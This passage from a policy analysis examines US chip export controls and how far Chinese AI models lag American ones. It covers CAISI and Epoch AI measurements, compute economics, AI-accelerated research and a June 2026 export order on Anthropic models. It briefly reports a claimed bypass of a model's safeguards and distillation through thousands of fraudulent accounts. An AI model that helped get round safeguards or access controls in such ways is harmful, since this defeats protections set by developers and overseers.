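The case for targeted vetting rests on how few applicants are likely to be a risk. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 foreign applicants intend to pass on sensitive technology, and that a check catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Checking all applicants would catch 9 people and flag about 500 innocent ones. If officials checked only the 1,000 applicants in sensitive fields with ties to military institutions, and 8 of the 10 were in that group, they would catch about 7 and wrongly flag about 50. They would miss about two more people but wrongly flag about 450 fewer, and would have more time for each suspicious case.

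Targeted restrictions work only if officials can identify the sensitive fields and institutions. The 1987 National Academies panel gave up trying to write general criteria for the technologies to control, and a Chinese researcher can move from a listed university to an unlisted one. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, prefers a simple ban on using federal money to work with listed institutions. A ban is easier to administer, but it also stops harmless projects.

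Supporters of openness argue that the United States stays ahead by attracting talented people and quickly using what they discover. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, points out that many Chinese graduates stayed in the United States, and that even those who went home first spent years producing papers and patents for American institutions. About four in five Chinese citizens with American science doctorates were still in the country five years after graduating. Between 2016 and 2019, however, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15 percent less likely to choose an American doctoral programme.

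Openness was easier to defend when the United States led in almost every field and the Soviet Union sent few students. China now publishes more papers in top journals than the United States does, so it can make better use of what it learns. But American scientists also have more to learn from China. Aghion and colleagues found that about a third of American papers in top journals have an author who works or has worked in China, and that about half of Chinese papers in those journals have such a link to the United States.

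Advocates of research security and defenders of open research agree on more than the political debate suggests. Vetting work on a few military technologies leaves most research open, and few defenders of openness object to screening who works in a missile laboratory. A rule like Canada's could address many of the concerns on both sides. NSF's ban is harder to justify on either side's grounds, because it excludes partners using lists that officials drew up mostly for other purposes, regardless of the research topic.

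## Have Chinese AI models stayed behind because of the controls?

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. US chip controls were in force the whole time, but they may not be the only cause of the lag, because Chinese developers also had less money. Estimates of the current gap range from a few weeks to most of a year.

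### How CAISI measures the gap

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government and, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, about 8 months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability, each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

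*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))*

It then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. Estimating difficulty lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests.

CAISI reports ability in points, and 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 13 times as high. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI also measures the gap in months by finding when American models were at V4's level. V4 performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about 8 months earlier.

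### Which tests to count

V4 was far behind on only three of CAISI's nine tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Olympiad and research science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
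| Competition maths (average of three tests) | 98% | 94% | 96% |

On science and maths, V4 was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months older. But CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, and hacking and abstract reasoning each had a single test, so those two tests made up about two-fifths of V4's result. A company that wants a model to answer customers' questions could reasonably object that neither matters to it. Outsiders also can't check the program-rewriting test, because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private. CAISI's parent department has an interest in showing that export controls work.

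CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one of the science tests. Keeping tests secret also has an advantage, because a developer can't train a model on tasks it has never seen. V4 did badly on both of the tests that CAISI considered safe from such training, which suggests that its public scores somewhat overstate its ability.

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. But DeepSeek itself said V4 was about 3 to 6 months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

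Public leaderboards make the gap look smaller still. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3 percent, according to the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

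A gap in test scores can't be converted into months. On CAISI's graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent and V4 scored 90, a difference of only six points, but V4 made two and a half times as many mistakes. As the leading models approach full marks, the scores of the models behind them will get closer to theirs even if the lag in months stays the same.

### Evaluations since May 2026

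In June the Chinese developer Z.ai (Zhipu) released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, then four months old. The overall lag therefore seemed to have shrunk from 8 months to 6. Some of the narrowing may come from a change in tests, because CAISI left out the abstract puzzles, on which V4 had done badly, and GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on seven of the eight tests both models took.

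A month later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came third on a popular index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer held, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

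In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated Kimi K3's lag on two indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and, using preliminary scores, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese developers do well. Epoch AI's index is the better measure of general ability because it covers more kinds of task and, like CAISI's method, accounts for their difficulty.

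Kimi K3's results were uneven. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

| Source | Chinese model | Months behind |
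|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3–6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| scaling01, on Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, on Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |

Apart from the last row, the estimates are fairly close, and most of them fall between four and eight months.

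Nearly all of them look backward, though, measuring how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. Measuring the technology lead itself requires a forecast. Chinese models will match Claude Mythos Preview around March 2027, according to scaling01's trend lines. Anthropic released that model to selected customers in April 2026, so the lag would be 11 months, about twice the backward-looking figure for Kimi K3. The forecast is less certain because it assumes that Chinese progress will continue at its recent pace, but it is closer to what a government wants to know.

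### Why a tenfold compute gap costs only months

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese models can lag by only a few months despite this gap because compute has diminishing returns. As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in compute improves a model by about the same amount, so the second tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the first for a similar improvement.

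Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 120 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released four months later. On Epoch AI's index, Grok 4 scored 147 and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145. This is an extreme case because Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, and it calls its figure for Grok 4's compute speculative. GPT-5 probably used about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored 150. A single index also misses some weaknesses. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking was behind even older American models on long software and hacking tasks.

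Developers who are behind can also learn from the leaders which methods work. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors produced similar models within months. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, may have needed only a tenth of o1's compute. Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers of American models, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to this practice.

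Copying doesn't remove the need for compute. A developer who learns of a new method on the day of its release still has to get it working and then train a model, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy known methods. American developers with ten times the chips can also use the many methods that DeepSeek publishes.

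Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people a developer can serve. CAISI ran V4 on Nvidia chips it rented, which was possible because DeepSeek publishes the model, so V4's scores would be the same even if DeepSeek could barely serve anyone. If two companies have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that company can serve ten times as many customers or put ten times as many AI agents to work on its own research. The scores would not reflect this difference until the research produced a better model.

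### Nvidia for training, Huawei for serving

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, on Nvidia H800s, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Its engineers worked around the H800's slower connections. DeepSeek's success is better evidence against the 2022 rule, which still allowed sales of the H800, than against the controls in general, though many people took it as proof that the controls had failed.

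Huawei's chips have been much less useful for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on them, with Huawei engineers on site, but never completed a successful run. The model was late, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei chips to serve users. If the report is right, the delay is some of the most direct evidence that the controls slowed a leading Chinese developer. The delay was also partly Beijing's doing, because officials had reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips.

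ByteDance and Tencent also said they would serve users with Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. Serving is easier to move to Huawei chips because each request is separate, and another chip can take over if one fails. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks, so unreliable software can ruin it. Each Huawei chip that serves users may still help with training indirectly by freeing an Nvidia chip for the next model.

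### Handicap or spur?

Chinese developers often say they need more chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap with American models may be widening. These statements deserve some weight because companies rarely like to admit weakness, though a founder who is behind may also find it convenient to blame US export controls.

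By contrast, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was less worried than before about the lack of advanced Chinese chips, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. But Ren has a commercial reason to be optimistic because Huawei sells the replacement chips, while DeepSeek has to train its models on them.

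There is stronger evidence that chip shortages have limited Chinese companies' ability to serve AI models. After R1 became popular, DeepSeek restricted outside companies' access to it, presumably because it did not have enough chips to meet demand. An executive at Tencent's cloud business warned that a shortage of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI. AI Frontiers also cites reports that up to 80 percent of the AI chips in China might be idle. Chips could be both scarce and idle because state-owned companies had bought many of them for badly run data centres that couldn't serve AI models reliably, where they were no help to DeepSeek.

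The opposing argument is that scarcity made Chinese developers efficient. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to DeepSeek's savings in memory and its use of AI-generated training data, and concludes that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. DeepSeek did invent methods that save a lot of compute, and shortages probably made it more willing to try them. DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to run than the American model of similar ability on five of the seven tests that CAISI compared, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. That advantage is useful, but it would not make up for having a tenth as many chips.

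Chinese AI companies also have reasons to economise besides the controls. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* lists weak Chinese chips and a shortage of capital alongside them. A start-up with a tenth of OpenAI's money would have to be frugal even if it could buy any chip.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that export controls are unlikely to slow rivals in developing better training methods, because doubling the compute available for experiments makes little difference. It finds that much tighter limits, at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute American developers used in 2025, might slow them. With a tenfold gap in compute, companies like Zhipu are at the edge of that range. They can probably keep finding good ideas, but they would need more compute than they have to try them on the largest models.

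The scarcity of chips seems to have spurred Chinese companies on, but held them back more. They have smuggled Nvidia chips, rented them abroad and paid triple for them. If scarcity helped on balance, they would probably have turned the chips down.

### How much of the lag comes from the controls

BIS announced its first broad chip controls in October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Chinese developers have therefore competed in this market only under the controls, so there is no earlier lag to compare with today's.

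A rough estimate can start from the diminishing returns. If each multiplication of compute brings the same improvement, then:

*delay due to controls = lag × log(extra compute) ÷ log(compute gap)*

"Extra compute" means how many times more compute Chinese developers would have had without the controls. The table uses Epoch AI's average lag of 7 months and a tenfold compute gap.

| Extra compute without controls | What it would take | Delay due to controls |
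|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Today's Chinese spending, at the lower estimate of what it would buy | 1 month |
| 2 times | The upper estimate for free access to chips | 2 months |
| 4 times | Free access, and two to three times today's Chinese spending | 4 months |
| 10 times | As much compute as the American developers | 7 months |

The first two rows use the earlier estimates that Chinese firms got 30 to 45 percent less compute than their money would otherwise have bought, and that without controls they might have had up to twice as much. On those figures, the controls account for one or two months of the seven-month lag.

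The result depends mainly on how much Chinese companies would have spent. If Liang was right that money was never the problem, the third row may be closer to the truth, at least for DeepSeek. The controls on chipmaking equipment also support the third row. AI Frontiers argues that if SMIC had had EUV machines from 2019, it would have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Chinese developers might then have had plenty of local chips, and investors might have had more reason to fund those developers. But American companies were investing four to five times as much, and the controls probably didn't cause most of that difference.

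The estimate also depends on how much copying helps Chinese developers. Epoch AI guesses that training on American models' answers makes up for a several-fold shortage of compute. If it cuts the effective gap from tenfold to threefold, then the threefold gap accounts for the seven-month lag, and doubling China's compute would shorten the lag by more than four months. The delay would be shorter than the table suggests if part of the lag has other causes. For instance, American companies pay young researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does and attract many of China's best. A delay of about two months is a reasonable central guess, but anything from one month to four would fit the evidence.

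The same formula applies to loosening the controls. McGuire argues that selling China 3 million H200s would help its developers close the gap with American models. That many chips would have more than doubled China's compute, which the formula converts to a little over two months.

The delay could grow, because Epoch AI expects the compute gap to widen in the next few years as American companies finish enormous data centres. If the gap went from tenfold to twentyfold, the lag would rise from seven months to about nine. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as its upper figure. The controls would cause only part of that increase, because American companies are also building faster. But the formula assumes that people do the research. If AI models take over more of it, the developer with more chips can also run more AI researchers,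 and a given gap in compute could put the follower more months behind than it does today.

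## Where earlier evidence does not carry over to frontier AI

Most of the evidence on export controls concerns manufactured products, such as milling machines, satellites and chips. A rival that loses access to one of these has to learn to build it, which can take years. An AI model is a file that anyone with enough of the right chips can run, and its developer may be only seven months ahead. The model may also help build its successor. Some earlier findings are therefore a poor guide to frontier AI, while others matter more than before.

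### Published, stolen and distilled models

Cold War export controls gained time partly because Western products were hard to reproduce. By contrast, a copy of an AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, works as well as the original. Weights are also much easier to move than heavy machinery. The largest milling machines that Toshiba sold to the Soviet Union weighed more than 220 tonnes each, while a trillion weights, at one byte each, fit on a pocket-sized drive.

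Some developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, have published the weights of leading models, and no government can now decide who uses them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Controls on data-centre chips can't stop people from using capabilities that run on a gaming PC.

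Stealing the best American model could erase a seven-month lead at once. But the lead would start to grow again with the next American model, unless the thieves also learned the methods behind it. They would also need chips to run what they stole. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold one copy of a trillion-parameter model, and a service with millions of users needs many such servers. Chip controls therefore limit what a rival gains from a theft, even though export controls are no better at stopping spies now than they were in the Cold War.

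Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compared distillation with training by trial and error, using models with 32 billion parameters. The model trained on R1's worked answers solved 72.6 percent of the problems in an American maths competition, while the one trained by trial and error solved 47 percent.

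Chinese developers have also distilled American models (trained their own models on the outputs) without permission, according to the American models' owners. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this complaint, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (fragments of words), the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. So distillation can't replace a model's general training, but it can teach skills such as programming and step-by-step reasoning, which developers add afterwards and which now account for much of a model's value.

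Distillation helps a follower catch up but is much less help in overtaking, because the follower can learn only from models it can access. If a developer keeps its best model for internal use, competitors cannot distil it. Copying is therefore a less severe problem than it was with 1990s encryption, where the full method was public.

### Months instead of years

The damage from an Entity Listing builds slowly. In the MITRE study, listed firms' reported losses kept growing for five years, and in that time an AI developer goes through many generations of models. BIS added Zhipu to the list in January 2025. Seventeen months later the company released GLM-5.2, which CAISI put about six months behind the best American models, close to the average Chinese lag since 2023. Zhipu is only one company and might have done better without the listing, but the listing did not stop it from competing. An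 AI developer may also be less exposed than a manufacturer, since it doesn't need a steady supply of American parts to keep selling, and it could legally rent chips abroad.

Governments are also slow to tighten export controls. BIS took a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800, and it did not control high-bandwidth memory until more than two years after it restricted AI chips. Both delays are longer than the American lead in AI models. In the Cold War, a delay of that length might have used up a fifth or less of the lead in computers.

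Some of the harm from controls comes too late to affect a short contest. In Esposito's study, an American research paper typically took about eight years to lead to a patent. If the next two or three years are decisive, most of the harm to university science will come after them, though all of it would matter in a contest lasting decades.

The price of using AI is also falling much faster than the price of anything in the earlier studies. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games. That price fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 66 percent a quarter, and by 32 percent a quarter two years later.

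If a Chinese developer reaches a given score seven months after an American one, the cheapest way to reach that score by then costs about a quarter as much at the average rate of price decline, or a twelfth as much at the early rate. The follower therefore pays far less to run its model. A Chinese firm with less efficient chips might not get the lowest price, and some of the early fall is probably profit that the first developer loses when competitors arrive. Roodman and Bye also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. A reader commenting on their article adds that the cost of real work may fall more slowly because people still have to check the results.

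On these figures, keeping a rival below a fixed level of AI capability gets harder every few months, so a control on AI can at best keep the rival behind a moving frontier. In EUV lithography, by contrast, the Dutch refusal has denied China the same kind of machine for seven years.

The leader's new models get cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so it can often compete with cheaper open models on price as well as ability. Falling prices therefore don't mean that the leader loses its customers to those models, as the economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*.

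### Better methods, and the chips to find them

Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building and training models, has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. He writes that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. (The largest may have used more, as a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out.)

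A training run of 10^26 operations is well within China's means. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second, and a large training run might use 40 percent of that. At that rate, the run would take 32,000 H100s about three months.

| Computing power | H100 equivalents | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's November 2026 limit for one data centre without a licence | 760 | 10 years |
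| Tencent's rented cluster in Japan | 34,000 | 3 months |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 5 weeks |
| All Chinese firms (ChinaTalk's estimate) | 2.8 million | 1 day |

The Horinger figure assumes that Huawei's chips work together as well as Nvidia's, which is doubtful given the reports of DeepSeek's failed training run. Nobody could realistically combine all of China's chips in one run, either. But even a much less efficient cluster could finish a run of this size in a few months. The chip controls haven't put such a run out of reach, although the new limit on rented chips would for a Chinese firm that had no other supply.

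The same figure shows a weakness in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled chips and the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released the following year. A limit based on training compute goes out of date as methods improve, much as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys did when computers got faster.

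Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers have to test each idea, often at several model sizes, and most ideas fail, so the final training run may use only a small part of the total compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) divides new methods into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly at large scale. In its experiments, the methods that help at any scale improved small models, so a developer with few chips can still find and use them. Such a developer will have more trouble with methods that need scale, because it may try a good idea on a small model, see no benefit and abandon it.

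Export controls slow Chinese developers by reducing how many ideas they can test and how many users they can serve, so the estimate that controls account for about two months of the Chinese lag doesn't depend on stopping any single training run. A rival that learns the results of such tests another way, by hiring a researcher or reading a paper, avoids much of that delay.

### If AI speeds up AI research

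In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed outside study of whether AI is speeding up its own development. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

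METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But when METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. Other reasonable ways of analysing the Anthropic data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions make the conclusion harder for outsiders to assess, but they also suggest that Anthropic thinks its lead lies in its methods and measurements, which no chip control covers.

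In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The two companies may differ in how much of their research they have automated. Google's position has also shifted. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

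A lead means something different when progress speeds up. Suppose the leader starts seven months ahead and then improves twice as fast as before. The table shows where the two sides stand after a year.

| Rival's speed | Gap, in months of progress at the old speed | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level | Time since the leader was at the rival's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19 | 19 months | 9.5 months |
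| 1.4 times faster | 14 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 2 times faster | 7 | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |

If only the leader speeds up, its lead nearly triples in a year. Comparing the rival with old American models, as CAISI and Epoch AI do, would show a gap of only nine and a half months, half the true lead. If both sides speed up equally, the lead halves, even though the difference in ability stays the same. Acceleration therefore lengthens the lead only if the rival doesn't share in it.

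Chips are the main reason why a rival might be left out. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

*speed of finding better methods = √(research labour × experiment compute)*

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, starts from the doubling and estimates the increase in research labour behind it. Some progress comes from using more training compute, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Squaring this gives a four- to ninefold increase in research labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so she thinks the current increase may be around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about twelvefold.

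In the same model, a rival with equally good staff but a tenth of the compute would find better methods at 32 percent of the leader's speed. If AI agents did all the research and the rival could run only a tenth as many of them, its speed would fall to 10 percent. On this reasoning, automated research makes a given compute gap much more damaging, because chips then supply the labour as well as the experiments.

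The model is incomplete because it leaves out copying. If Chinese developers had advanced at a third of the American speed, they would have fallen about eight months further behind each year since 2023, and they haven't. They must have made up most of the difference by learning from American models and published methods. They could keep doing so unless American companies stop releasing their best models or the methods become too numerous to copy in time.

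AI may also run into limits that more chips can't remove. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing what to work on. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

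If the acceleration is real and lasts, it strengthens the case for chip controls more than anything in the Cold War record does. It also makes slowing one's own side more harmful, because a control that delays American developers by a month now loses them twice as much progress as it would have at the old speed.

### Few suppliers of chips, more of models

Buyers who couldn't get American satellites or encryption software could turn to suppliers in other countries. Advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, so the United States needs help from only a handful of governments. CoCom needed agreement from almost all of NATO. Export controls should therefore work better for advanced chips than the satellite and encryption cases suggest, and the evidence from controls on EUV machines and HBM supports this.

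But concentration doesn't help control ordinary chipmaking tools, because many companies sell them. When the United States restricted its exports of these tools to China, exports from other countries rose. Dominance can also shift from one country to another, as American carmakers found when China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets.

Models are closer to satellites. The best ones are American, but a foreign company that can't get one can download a Chinese open-weight model that is a few months behind. For translating documents or answering customers' questions, the difference may hardly matter. Restricting access to American models would mostly move such companies to Chinese ones. It would hold back only those who need the most capable models, such as someone looking for unknown flaws in well-defended software.

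### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the United States tried such a control. Anthropic launched two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter tells one company that a particular export needs a licence, without a public rule. The government had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip the same way.

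The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so most public knowledge of its contents comes from Anthropic, lawyers and reporters. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

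An administration official gave the reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The aim was apparently more to keep a tool for cyberattacks from attackers than to preserve a technology lead.

Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were American, so it switched off both models for everyone (Hoefer, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, 2026). Two weeks later, Commerce let it supply some trusted American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). Commerce ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*), after a security review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export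 restrictions*, 2026). The order had lasted 18 days.

The order covered two products and every foreign buyer, the same combination that did so much harm to American satellite makers. Satellite makers kept their American customers, but Anthropic also lost the use of its best products at home because its online service had no equivalent of a customs check. A company could prepare for a future order by verifying its users' nationality, but that would be expensive and intrusive, and it would exclude many people who pose no risk.

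The order probably did little to hold back China. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from its services since September 2025, and the fraudulent accounts it reported suggest that a determined developer could get around such a ban. Eighteen days was also too short to test whether losing access to a model slows a rival's research.

The legal precedent may matter more. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Commerce had never used export law against the mere use of an AI model. A foreign company choosing a supplier now has to consider that Washington might cut off an American model overnight, whereas the company would keep any open-weight model it had already downloaded. Arabsat made a similar choice in 2003, when it bought European satellites because it feared American licensing delays.

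### What is a few months' lead worth?

Whether to accept the costs of export controls depends on when AI will matter most. For people who expect AI to become decisive soon, a few more months of lead could be worth almost any commercial loss. Cotra calculates that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though she doesn't treat this as a firm forecast. If AI far beyond human ability is even fairly likely in the next few years, the side that builds it first might gain a military or scientific advantage that the other could never recover from, and chip sales in 2032 would then matter little.

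A short lead could be valuable even without superintelligence. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and if defenders get it several months earlier, they can repair many of the flaws before anyone exploits them. A lead also gives a developer time to be careful. Kaplan, replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discusses limits on capability that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A developer that is a year ahead can stop for six months and still be first, but one that is only six weeks ahead can't, or at least will be very reluctant to stop for that long.

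These arguments depend on what the leader does with the time. Competition among American companies may use up the lead, since OpenAI won't necessarily wait just because Chinese companies are far behind. The controls also seem to have provided only about two months of the American lead, which is enough time to repair some software but not enough for a long pause.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, would judge the contest by how widely each country uses the technology. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy matters much more for lasting power than inventing it first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools and mass production more widely, helped by a large supply of ordinary engineers, and became the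 leading economic power. In the 1980s Japan overtook American firms in memory chips and consumer electronics. Many people expected its economy to overtake America's too, but American businesses used computers more widely, and the American economy stayed ahead.

If AI follows this pattern, a seven-month lead in the best model will hardly matter to a process that takes decades. Roodman and Bye's prices support this, because a capability that costs a thirteenth as much within a year is soon available to any country with the skills to use it. Losing markets would then do serious harm. Foreign companies that build their systems around Chinese chips and models may stay with them for years, and the revenue will pay for Chinese research. Driving away foreign scientists would be worse, since a broad supply of skilled people is so important in Ding's history.

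AI may spread faster than electricity or computers did, because people can use it over the internet without rebuilding a factory. More than a billion already do. AI also helps to invent its successors far more than past technologies did, so the historical pattern may not hold.

Ding's theory also doesn't necessarily favour selling China more chips, because widespread use of AI takes a lot of computing power. By ChinaTalk's count and Epoch AI's estimate of the American share, China has about two H100 equivalents for every thousand people and the United States has about 42. Many of the American chips serve foreign users, so the difference in computing power serving each country's own users is smaller. Controls that keep chips scarce could slow the spread of AI through China's economy as much as they slow its best laboratories. Someone who accepts Ding's theory could therefore support strict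 limits on chips while opposing limits on American models, students and research.

The two sides' disagreement can be put as a break-even probability. Suppose a control lengthens the lead by *G* months in the next few years and shortens it by *L* months later, once China's own supply has grown. If a month is worth the same in either period, the control is worthwhile when:

*chance that the next few years are decisive > L ÷ (G + L)*

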